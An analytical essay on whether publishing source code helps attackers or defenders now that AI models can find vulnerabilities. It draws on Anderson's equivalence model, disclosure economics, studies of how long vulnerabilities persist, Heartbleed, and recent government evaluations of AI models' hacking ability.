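*Open Source Isn't a Security Boon*, an opinion piece published in the Wall Street Journal in April 2026, added AI to the older argument that open code helps attackers. Most public code used to be safe from most attackers simply because few skilled people had time to read through it. AI systems can now do much of that reading at little expense.

Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, acted on this reasoning the same month and stopped publishing its code after five years. In Pumfleet (2026), *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive gave security as the only reason. FOSS Force, an open-source news site, quoted him as saying that openness was "increasingly like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company kept a separate open version for hobbyists.

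Cal.com, a scheduling firm, is not part of critical infrastructure, but its situation is close to the best case for secrecy. It runs its software on its own servers, so an outsider who cannot read the source may have no compiled copy to study either. The maker of a substation controller cannot get the same benefit, because an attacker can buy the device and study the compiled code in it. Even for Cal.com, the gain is uncertain. The news site It's FOSS pointed out that the company had already rewritten how its live service handled logins and data, so the public code was no longer a reliable guide to what it ran. The site also objected that Cal.com treated AI purely as an attacker's tool, when defenders can use it on the same code.

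Red Hat replied that secrecy does not shorten the time a provider takes to investigate and fix a flaw after someone finds it, and may lengthen that time. This is probably right, but it leaves out the main benefit that supporters of secrecy claim, which is that attackers find the flaw later or never.

IBM, whose subsidiary Red Hat sells open-source software, made a similar case in *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026), a statement named after an Anthropic AI model that is adept at finding flaws. The statement argued that openness becomes a practical matter once other institutions rely on a technology. On the other side, Meerah Rajavel, chief information officer of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, asked on a company podcast since when open source had been secure, though her wider argument was mostly about open-weight AI models. *Depuis quand l'open source est-il sécurisé ?* (Goodtech,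 2026), from a French site with ties to the open-source firm Linagora, likened her remarks to Microsoft's old attacks on Linux.

In July 2026, Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's work on open source, extended the accusation to many proprietary vendors. Black told CyberScoop, in *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, that these vendors were using the alarm about AI to spread "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" about open source and so attract attention and, "I presume, public money". The presumption about money is reasonable, given O'Dowd's example, but Black offered no evidence for it in the interview, and a vendor with something to sell may still be right about the risk. Black also called open-source software the safest means of building large public infrastructure when people use it responsibly and maintain it together. The CISA guidance that Black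 was praising is more cautious. It describes open-source software as "no more or less risky than other software" and says its advantage is that agencies can assess the code for themselves.

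## The case that openness alone decides little

Both sides agree that publishing source code makes flaws easier to find, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued that secrecy slows attackers but also prevents repairs. Under certain idealized conditions, he argued, these effects exactly offset each other, so openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

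### Why the two effects cancel

Testers find the obvious flaws first. Ten minutes of testing may turn up a flaw that appears about every ten minutes, while a flaw that appears once in 10,000 hours will probably take about that long to find. Engineers saw in the bug records of IBM mainframes in the 1980s that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing if it has to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

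To put this into mathematics, give each flaw i a rate rᵢ, the chance that an hour of random testing will reveal it. After t hours, the chance that nobody has found it is e^(−rᵢt). If programmers repair each flaw as soon as someone finds it, the remaining flaws turn up at a total rate of

R(t) = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢt)

Easy flaws have almost certainly gone by then. Very hard ones are still there but hardly ever turn up, so most failures come from flaws that take roughly t hours to find. Anderson's appendix borrows a method from statistical mechanics to argue that, in a large system, about as many flaws take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as take 1,000 to 10,000. In symbols, the number of flaws with rates between r and r + dr is (K/r)dr, which gives

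R(t) = ∫ r × (K/r) × e^(−rt) dr = K/t

K depends on how good the code was to begin with, and a lower K is better. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate.

Now suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find, so that each rᵢ becomes rᵢ/λ. If testers had the source and only attackers lack it, the attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(λt), and secrecy has helped. But if the testers lacked it too, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours with the source, and

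R(t) = Σ (rᵢ/λ) e^(−rᵢt/λ) = (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

The λ has disappeared. (The formulas in the body of the paper omit the factor rᵢ, and the step with λ does not follow from them as printed. The appendix includes the factor, and with it both results hold.)

Suppose K = 10, t = 100,000 hours and λ = 4, within the range of 3 to 5 that Anderson later quoted for mature systems. With public source, flaws turn up at a rate of 10/100,000 per hour, so an attacker needs 10,000 hours on average to find one. With hidden source, the same testing is equivalent to only 25,000 hours, so an attacker who obtained the source would need 2,500 hours. An attacker without it takes four times as long, which is again 10,000 hours.

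Some people took this to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), Anderson corrected them by comparing his result with the theorem that a seller earns the same on average from any well-behaved auction. Real bidders broke that theorem's assumptions, so small differences in the rules helped some European governments raise huge sums from mobile-phone licences while others raised very little. Anderson's theorem likewise assumes that flaws are plentiful and independent, that people find them at random and that somebody fixes them at once.

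### Where the balance tips

The table shows the worked example with one condition changed at a time. Each figure is the average number of hours an attacker needs to find a usable flaw.

| Situation | Public source | Hidden source |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The company's testers have the source, but attackers do not | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Public code gets twice as much testing | 20,000 | 10,000 |
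| Public code gets a fifth as much testing | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Both owners leave one easy flaw unrepaired | 99 | 385 |
| Only the owner of the hidden code leaves it unrepaired | 10,000 | 385 |
| The operator has not installed a published repair | 10 | 40 |

The second row describes most proprietary software, since a company's own staff can read its code. Anderson replied that outside users soon do far more testing than the staff. Even if each outsider were 100 times less efficient than an insider, 20,000 outsiders would match 200 insiders. His argument is persuasive for crashes, but less so for vulnerabilities, which people seldom trigger by accident. A company with many skilled testers and well-guarded code therefore has an advantage in this model.

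Testers may also be less motivated than attackers. Anderson observed that evaluators paid by the vendor often find far fewer flaws than the rivals and students who attack a product after its release. If this halves the value of testing for both open and closed code, an attacker needs 5,000 hours in either case. Openness matters only if publishing the code changes who tests it. Public code may attract outsiders who would never have tested a closed product, or everyone may assume that somebody else is reading it. Anderson doubted that volunteers would examine Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as an enemy government might.

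Secrecy can discourage testing too. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine customers' PINs with special processors whose design was fairly obscure, and few people outside the payments industry took an interest in them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and others soon found many more. Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective.

Delays in repairing flaws can outweigh all of this. Suppose an owner knows about a flaw that a reader of the source would find in 100 hours, but doesn't repair it. The time an attacker needs to find a flaw drops from 10,000 hours to 99 if the source is public and to 385 if it is hidden. Secrecy helps somewhat if both owners are negligent, but an open project that repairs the flaw is far safer than a closed vendor that does not. According to Anderson, IBM used to fix mainframe bugs the eighth time somebody reported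 them. He also says that his team gave another vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

Closed-source code has an advantage when operators are slow to patch, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and studying the repair takes longer without the source. If it takes 10 hours with the source and 40 without it, the operator of the closed product gains 30 hours, which makes little difference to a power company that needs months to schedule an update. In 2005 Anderson thought delays in patching might be the dominant factor in network security, because most attacks used flaws for which patches already existed.

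The number of flaws also matters. Suppose a program has only five, each of which takes an average of 20,000 hours to find with the source. After 100,000 hours of testing, the chance that at least one is left is about 3 per cent if the testers had the source and 82 per cent if they did not. Attackers then find flaws in the closed program at more than ten times the rate they do in the open one, even though they are slower without the source. With less than about 37,000 hours of testing, however, the closed program is safer.

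At the other extreme, Anderson imagined a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spent a million hours would remove about 1,000 flaws, with roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attacker's was among them. Testing hardly improves such a program, so hiding the source would just raise the attacker's time to 4,000 hours. On this reasoning, publication should help most with small programs that experts test thoroughly, such as encryption libraries, and least with huge ones.

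Open and closed code may differ in quality from the start, which would change K. Anderson suggested that programmers take more care when strangers will read their work. He also noted that Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have had far more testing. He inferred that Linux compensated with better code or more effective testing. The inference is shaky because the count measures only the flaws people found that year, and more users may also mean more people looking.

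### Whether a repair is worth announcing

All these calculations assume that finding and repairing flaws leaves fewer for attackers. The security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Imagine that a researcher finds a flaw nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw, and they break into machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody finds the flaw again, it costs nothing. But there is a probability p that an attacker will find it and use it privately, at a cost of C_priv, before the public attacks begin anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the expected cost only if

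p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks would do 100 units of damage and private ones 25, finding and disclosing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if p, the chance that attackers would find the same flaw themselves, is more than 80 per cent. It could be that high only if researchers and attackers are searching a small supply of flaws. Rescorla found only weak evidence that discoveries were using up the supply, in open or closed programs, although Andy Ozment later found that the rate of discovery had declined in OpenBSD's older code. If the supply is nearly endless, more readers will produce more announcements and more attacks without making the software much safer, which would remove most of the advantage that Raymond claimed for having many people read the code.

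Rescorla argued that even if someone is certain to find the flaw again, a loss next year is better than the same loss today. If future losses are discounted at 3 per cent a year and flaws are depleted as fast as his data allowed, private attacks would have to add about 12 per cent to the cost before reporting was worthwhile. He thought even 10 per cent unlikely, because attackers get noticed and word leaks out.

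In critical systems, public attacks may not do more damage than secret ones, since a spy who stays quiet inside a power company's network could do far more damage than ordinary criminals do after a flaw is announced. If secret attacks would do 900 units of damage and public ones 100, reporting a flaw is worthwhile once the chance that attackers would find it on their own is above 10 per cent. Rescorla's inequality is sound, but the result depends on damage that he had no good way to measure.

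He also pointed out that a company with closed code may be able to hide a fix in a routine update, whereas an open project generally cannot fix anything without showing the change to everyone. The security-training company PentesterLab (2026) describes open-source maintainers trying to get round this by mixing security fixes with renamed variables and other unrelated changes, so that attackers would take longer to work out what had changed. This worked reasonably well because human readers have limited attention, so it is a poor defence against AI. Companies have a similar problem, since attackers can compare the compiled program before and after an update.

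### What attackers learn by trying

Swire considers what attackers can find out for themselves. One example is a pit covered with leaves on a path to a house. It may well catch the first intruder, but a survivor can tell everyone else where it is. The pit can become useful again if the owner keeps moving it. By contrast, intruders can come and go without learning that a hidden camera exists.

Secrecy about how most software works wears off quickly, because attackers can buy a copy of a mass-market program and attack it thousands of times in private at almost no cost. A utility's monitoring system is different, because the utility can use public code throughout its network and still keep secret which unusual events will set off an alarm.

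Swire developed these ideas in a 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which Harvard's Cybersecurity Wiki summarises. He asked separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Military planners generally expect it to help the enemy a great deal and their own side very little, while advocates of open source expect the opposite. If disclosure would help both sides, as with intelligence about a planned attack, defenders try to share the information only among themselves. If both sides already know the information, disclosing it has little effect.

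Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, when its owner cannot reach friendly users without also reaching attackers, and when nobody can order users to act. libexpat meets all three conditions. Pipping has no list of the manufacturers that use the library and no authority over them, so a public notice is the only way to reach them all. By contrast, a navy that runs a control program on 20 ships knows where every copy is and can order each captain to install a fix.

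The model rates its factors only as "high" or "low", and Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that Swire had underestimated how hard it is to judge how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who thinks they learn little will assume there are weeks to spare when there may be days. Swire agreed in a comment that this was often hard to estimate. The effects of publishing a flaw are easier to measure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure made attacks come sooner and reach more of the potential targets, but did not change their total volume. Earlier attacks are a problem for operators who patch slowly, even if the volume stays the same.

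Owners also publish or hide code for reasons other than security. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's 2006 sequel treated competition as a largely separate motive. A company may keep its code private to protect a product from competitors even where publication would make it safer, so its choice is weak evidence about security.

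### CISA's test, tried on libexpat

According to the magazine Open Source For You, CISA published the guidance that Black praised, *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*, on 30 July 2026 to help civilian agencies carry out two presidential orders. The guidance's statement that open source is no more or less risky than other software applies to open source in general, so a particular component may still be dangerous.

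Much of the guide's advice concerns conditions that Anderson's theorem assumes. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* reports that agencies should have a formal process for reviewing and approving open-source tools before they adopt them. According to the email company Paubox, the guide also advises agencies to record the components they use and covers what to do about a new flaw that has no patch. The guide gives separate advice on open-weight AI models.

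CISA offers its C4 Framework for judging a component. OffSeq's *CISA's OSS Security Principles and Practices* describes the framework as covering codebase, community, conduct and configuration. If those words have their ordinary meanings, an agency could apply them to libexpat roughly as follows.

The codebase gives some cause for concern because the library reads files that may come from strangers, which lets an attacker choose its input. The run of vulnerabilities found in 2026 may partly reflect more people searching for them. An agency with the right staff can test the code for itself.

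The community is the weakest point, because the project depends heavily on one maintainer and Munich's funding is temporary. The project's conduct is much better, since it publishes notes explaining its fixes, is frank about its shortages, and resumed work in August as promised.

Operators decide how their systems are configured. A utility that doesn't need the RTU500's IEC 61850 functions can switch them off to avoid January's two libexpat flaws without waiting for new firmware. If it does need them, it has to plan for the months between a fix in the library and a repaired controller.

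An agency that asked only whether libexpat's code was open would have missed that the project went from having no funding to having a paid maintainer in 2026. The agency could ask nearly all of the same questions about a proprietary XML library, though it would probably have to rely on the vendor for answers about the codebase. It could reasonably approve libexpat, keep a record of every product that contains it, and find out before Munich's funding ends who will pay for the next repair.

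## Who finds the flaws first

Anderson's model does not specify how fast friendly readers find flaws compared with attackers. Several researchers collected data on parts of this question between 2006 and 2022, when people did most of the searching with fairly simple tools. AI models now do much of that work, so the studies are partly out of date, but they are still the best record of what publishing code achieved before AI models could read it.

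### How long flaws stayed in public code

In 2004, Rescorla found little evidence that discovering flaws was reducing the number left to find. Two other researchers thought the data too weak to settle this, because the database Rescorla used did not reliably record when each flaw entered a program. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined the code of OpenBSD, which they chose because its developers put security first and every change to its code is on public record. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each by hand to the version that introduced it.

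Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the code when the study period began, and half of those took at least 2.6 years to find. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and Ozment and Schechter estimated with a statistical model that people had found about two-thirds of them. The number left to find was therefore falling, but slowly, and in a project that had already audited its own code before the study began. Ozment and Schechter could not rule out that reports fell because people were searching less hard, since a vulnerability report does not record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill.

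In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both had become more secure, though today's programmers did not necessarily write more secure code.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt carried out the largest of these studies, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL, and wrote a program that used each project's record of changes to estimate how long a flaw had been there before developers fixed it. They checked the program against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced. Its estimates were poor for single flaws but good for averages, which were about four months too long.

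The average vulnerability had been in the code for 1,501 days, or about four years. The figure was about two years for Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, and seven for OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly follow the curve of radioactive decay, so the share of flaws still unrepaired after t days is

S(t) = e^(−t/1501)

Half of the flaws were gone after 1,041 days, but about 30 per cent were still there after five years. These figures cover only flaws that somebody eventually found, so they don't measure how many remain.

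The average age of the flaws repaired each year was also rising, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought programmers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them. If programmers had instead been clearing out old mistakes and making fewer new ones, the shape of the curve should have changed, and it did not. Their conclusion is compatible with the OpenBSD result, because Ozment and Schechter followed a fixed body of old code, which can get cleaner while new code adds mistakes.

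The Darmstadt team also looked for the effect of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program malformed input until something breaks. Open-source projects widely adopted modern fuzzers around 2016. The researchers expected a burst of discoveries of very old flaws in Linux, followed by shorter flaw lifetimes as the tools caught new mistakes early. They saw neither, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a new tool will soon rid a large program of flaws.

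In a later analysis of 125,000 Linux kernel bugs, discussed in Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, bugs went undetected for an average of 2.1 years, compared with 4.7 years for the Linux vulnerabilities in the Darmstadt study. The larger set probably consists mostly of ordinary bugs, which users run into by accident.

None of this research covers proprietary software. Outsiders cannot trace a mistake in Windows to the day a programmer made it, so nobody knows whether four years is better or worse than the proprietary average. Still, four years is long enough to show that publishing code did not lead people to find its flaws quickly.

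### Whether more people helped

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's Law in 2009 on the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat's operating system. They report in their abstract that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to contain a vulnerability.

The design is clearest in Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, which used updated data. Meneely counted the developers who had changed each of 10,454 files in the 16 months before release, then checked which files turned out to contain a vulnerability over the next five years. Only 284 did, or about 3 per cent. Among files with nine or more developers, the share was 44.4 per cent. But those files made up only 9.5 per cent of all the vulnerable ones, so an inspector who read nothing else would have missed most of the vulnerable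 files.

This is weak evidence against Raymond, because people who change a file are its authors, while his claim was largely about people who test and read other people's work. Files that many people change also tend to be complicated and important, which attracts both programmers and security researchers. Meneely also found that files were more likely to be vulnerable when separate groups of developers had worked on them without otherwise working together, which supports Raymond.

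A 2014 study by Meneely and seven colleagues came closer to testing the effect of having more people read code. They examined 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, in which developers check each other's changes, and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviews had missed. Files reviewed by more people were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. This does not prove that extra reviewers do harm, because risky code may attract more reviewers. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had worked on earlier security repairs, which fits Schneier's view that security review needs experts.

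Another Chromium study, published in 2015, compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities and found only a weak association between them. The files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most vulnerabilities. A project can therefore be very good at clearing ordinary bugs, as Raymond's was, without being good at finding security holes.

### Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which at the time encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. To check that a connection was still alive, OpenSSL let one computer send a short message, state its length, and ask the other computer to return the message. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory. This could include passwords or the secret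 key that protected the whole site.

The mistake had been in released versions for about two years, where anyone could have read it. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, later said of the damaging flaws found in open code that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. The foundation responded with a scheme to fund important projects. Schneier (2020), in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, repeated his 1999 warning that making code public doesn't mean anyone has evaluated it.

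Two years was fast for OpenSSL, given the seven-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues calculated. Heartbleed is alarming because so many people relied on the code and the error was so simple. Its discovery also complicates both sides' arguments. A Google engineer and a team at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently at about the same time, so the chance Rescorla discusses, that somebody else will find the same flaw, can be high. The Codenomicon team found it while improving a testing tool, which suggests that a similar flaw in a closed product would not have been safe from discovery either.

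### Attacks on open and closed software

In 2010 Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied what attackers did once a flaw was known. He matched 400 million alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of known attacks, to the software and vulnerability involved. Attacks on flaws in open-source software came three days sooner and nearly 50 per cent more often than attacks on flaws in closed-source software, according to a news report reposted by HITB, a security conference organiser. Ransbotham also wrote, in a passage quoted by LinuxInsider, that the attacks reached more of their potential targets.

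Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected within days in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010). He pointed out that a single widely attacked bug in WordPress, an open-source program for running websites, could skew the result. He also noted that Microsoft released patches in monthly bundles, and an attacker needs only one working exploit from each, while open-source projects published fixes one at a time. Finally, the alerts left out attacks on undisclosed flaws. Aitel did not reanalyse the data, so his objections show only how the result could be wrong.

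Even if Ransbotham was right, the study measured how quickly attackers used flaws that others had announced, so it could not show who found them first. Three days may determine whether a company that patches within a week is compromised, but they hardly matter to a substation operator who waited 115 days just to learn that the libexpat flaws affected the controller.

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) is the most direct comparison. It covers eight open and nine closed packages that did similar jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. Schryen took their published vulnerabilities from the US government's national database and searched for patches by hand. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median severity was 5.7 for the typical open package and 6.8 for the typical closed one. The median share of vulnerabilities without a patch was 17.6 per cent for open packages and 30.4 per cent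 for closed ones.

Schryen concluded that open and closed packages did not differ significantly, and that a vendor's own policy mattered more than whether its code was public. For example, Microsoft had left 4 per cent of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched but 66 per cent of those in Internet Explorer 7. The conclusion about policy is convincing, but the finding of no significant difference is less so, because with only 17 packages a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The gap in the share of highly severe flaws, 30 per cent against 46, came close (p = 0.06). No open package left more than about 26 per cent of its known flaws unpatched, far less than Internet Explorer 7.

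### Why a count of vulnerabilities cannot settle it

Schryen's figures show what happens when people rank software by the number of published vulnerabilities.

| Open package | Published flaws | Unpatched | Closed package | Published flaws | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 167 | 34 | Internet Explorer 7 | 74 | 49 |
| Thunderbird 1 | 110 | 6 | Outlook Express 6 | 23 | 15 |
| Apache 2 | 80 | 21 | IIS 5 | 83 | 40 |
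| OpenOffice 2 | 19 | 4 | Office 2003 | 99 | 4 |

Microsoft's browser and email program have fewer flaws in total than their open-source counterparts, but more that remain unpatched. The open-source office suite has fewer flaws in total than Microsoft's, and the two suites have the same number unpatched.

A program's published flaw count is the number of flaws it contains, multiplied by the share people find and the share of those they report. Suppose one program has 1,000 flaws, and people find 10 per cent and report half of those, giving a published count of 50. A safer program has only 400 flaws, but people search it more thoroughly, find 40 per cent and report them all. Its published count is 160, which makes it look more than three times worse than the first.

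The share of flaws that are publicly reported probably differs between open and closed code. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that a vendor can repair a flaw silently, so that it never enters the public record, and that this happens more often with proprietary software. Open-source projects have done it too. OpenBSD's developers repaired numerous flaws without reporting them before the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The number of entries in the public catalogue may also differ from the number of flaws, because one entry may cover several related mistakes. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006), an analysis of that catalogue, cautions that its data came from an "uncontrolled population" of researchers and vendors with diverse goals.

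Steven Christey of MITRE suggested better evidence in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (2006), a message to a security mailing list. He recommended asking who had audited a program, how thoroughly, and how complicated the latest flaws were. The latest flaws in the email program Sendmail at the time, for instance, were complex and not obvious, which suggests researchers had already found the easy ones. Cowan (2006), who worked at the software company Novell, replied that a product's past record was still a very good predictor of its future security, because developers' habits change slowly. Cowan's point is useful for judging one project over time but does not help much in comparing two projects that different people have searched with different effort.

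### What AI changed

All these studies assumed that people skilled at reading code were scarce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, saw that change quickly in 2026. It said that two models released that April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps it had observed. Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

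By December 2026, the institute had reported that two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). Nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. The conditions helped them, because their safeguards were off, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

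Organisations have also used Mythos-class models to search real software. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert*, an article for the trade publication SecureWorld, that Anthropic gave Mythos to about 200 vetted organisations for defensive work. By late May they had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code and 271 flaws in an early build of Firefox.

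The OpenBSD flaw must have entered the code around 1999, so it survived most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and two more decades of reading by unusually careful programmers. The Firefox total exceeds the number of vulnerabilities Schryen counted for Firefox 2 over more than two years, though the two counts may not use the same definition. These results strongly suggest that human readers had missed many findable flaws in even the best-maintained public code. They do not show that closed code had fewer flaws. The vetted group included Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and the figure of 10,000 isn't broken down by type of software.

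Defenders had the strongest models first in this case, but only by a few months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 tasks that tested skills such as finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and reverse engineering. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Anyone can run an open-weight model privately, so defenders with early access to a closed model have a few months to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar help.

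Some headlines report no gap, but AISI's broader tests are better evidence. Sivesind writes that GLM-5.2 "matched Mythos", citing a test by the security company Semgrep, but Semgrep's figures do not include Mythos. The test covered one kind of flaw, in which a website shows a user another person's record when the user changes a number in the request. On a measure that combines missed flaws with false alarms, GLM-5.2 scored about 39 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 32 to 37 per cent.

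In August 2026 Z.ai published a ledger of flaws that its models had found. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported more than 2,400 findings, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The company had an interest in reporting a large total because it announced a new model on the same day. Many AI findings, from all sources, have yet to be fixed. But the ledger shows that organisations in rival countries are now searching the same public code on a large scale, and that at least one of them reports a good part of what it finds, though it cannot show what companies or intelligence services have kept to themselves.

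Open code has an advantage it lacked in 2014, because a volunteer, a university or a foreign company can now use an AI model to check an XML library that no expert would have chosen to read. This greatly weakens Zemlin's complaint, since attention is no longer so scarce. Attackers can do the same, however. With closed source, only the owner can give a model the original code, which is an advantage only if the owner does so thoroughly.

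### Whether compiled code is still hidden

The owner's advantage depends on how much harder it is to find flaws in a program without its source code. A compiled program still contains all the flaws, but reverse-engineering is tedious and few people are good at it, which is why keeping the source secret used to delay outsiders for so long.

AI models are good at this kind of tedious work. By October 2026, hobbyists were using them to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that had taken volunteer teams years. That month, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that the hobbyist site decomp.dev was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explained that games suit AI agents well because an agent can automatically compare its version with the original, correct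 any differences, and repeat until the two match.

The same method should work on much other software people can buy, including the firmware in industrial equipment if they can extract it. This further weakens Allchin's argument for keeping the workings of Windows secret.

An agent that can rebuild a program's source code may still fail to find its flaws. It can check whether its reconstruction matches the original, but no equally simple check shows that a section of code is safe. To confirm a suspected flaw, the agent usually has to make the program misbehave, which is harder with a pump controller than with a game because the controller's software may need special hardware to run. Some manufacturers also encrypt their firmware or scramble the compiled code to slow analysis. The rebuilt source also lacks the record of past changes, which in an open project shows attackers exactly what code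 each repair changed.

The most important limit is that the attacker needs a copy of the program. A tax authority that runs its own software on its own servers, as Cal.com does, never distributes one. AI can help an outsider probe the live service, but it cannot reconstruct the code without a copy.

### What source access is still worth

The British government issued guidance for public bodies, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, after some organisations had begun to restrict their public code. It accepts that source code helps attackers search for flaws faster and that AI may speed them up further. But it calls the advantage "usually incremental" compared with the effect of the flaws themselves and how quickly they are fixed, since attackers can also probe live services, fuzz them or analyse compiled programs. This judgement is sensible for a well-run service, though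 it rests on user research and the guidance gives no measurements.

Anderson's λ is the factor by which hiding the source slows a search for flaws. In the earlier example, the company's testers had the source and attackers did not. λ was 4, so the attackers needed 40,000 hours instead of 10,000. If AI reduced λ to 1.2, they would need only 12,000 hours, and secrecy would lose most of its value. If λ is 20 for a program that never leaves its owner's servers, they would need 200,000 hours.

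On the evidence so far, access to source code probably still gives an attacker a significant advantage in attacking private, custom-built systems. For products that anyone can buy, the advantage is probably small and shrinking, at least for an attacker who can afford a strong model. Nobody has published a direct measurement of either advantage, and the results from AISI, Anthropic's partners and Z.ai do not separate the effect of source access from the effect of the model's skill.

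An experiment could measure λ fairly cheaply. Researchers would take a few hundred programs, including some industrial firmware, and give the same model the same budget under three conditions: with the source code, with only the compiled program, and with only a connection to a running copy. For each condition, they would count the distinct flaws for which the model produced a working exploit and divide by the cost. The ratio between the conditions would be λ. The programs' flaws and source code would have to be absent from the model's training data, since the model might otherwise reproduce memorized answers.

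Ozment and Schechter suggested in 2006 that the cost of finding a flaw might be a better measure of security than the number of flaws reported. At the time, they could only hope for a market in vulnerabilities that would reveal that cost. With AI models, it can be read from the bill for using them. AISI already records this cost, and found that on tasks both models solved reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

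A second experiment could estimate how many flaws are left. Suppose two models search the same program separately. One finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second model has found 40 per cent of the first one's flaws. If it has also found 40 per cent of all the flaws in the program, the total is 80/0.4, or 200, of which 60 remain undiscovered. Two models trained on similar material will tend to find the same flaws, so the true total would probably be higher. The overlap would also give a rough value for Rescorla's p, the chance that an attacker will find a flaw that a defender has already found. A large overlap would make it urgent to report and repair each discovery, in open and closed code alike, while with a small one both sides could keep searching for years and rarely find the same flaw.

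## Whether sabotage can hide in public code

Heartbleed and the integer overflow in libexpat were accidents. A saboteur adds a flaw on purpose and tries to hide it or make it look like an accident. Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, so some officials worry most about who those strangers answer to.

O'Dowd made that argument against Linux in 2004. Its most prominent supporter now is Tom Cotton, who chairs the US Senate's intelligence committee. Cotton (2025) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on 17 December that foreign states had begun to exploit a community that "assumes that contributors are benevolent". Cotton cited a back door in the program XZ Utils and the component fast-glob, whose only maintainer is in Russia. He added that Alibaba and Huawei are among the world's top 20 contributors to open source, and that Chinese law can compel companies to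 help the state. He wanted the government to learn where its open-source code comes from and to track what developers in adversary nations contribute, but he did not ask for a ban.

The ranking is the weakest piece of this evidence because it reflects work that Alibaba and Huawei contributed under their own names. Reviewers therefore know whose work to check closely, and a saboteur would probably avoid being identified this way.

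### One maintainer in Russia

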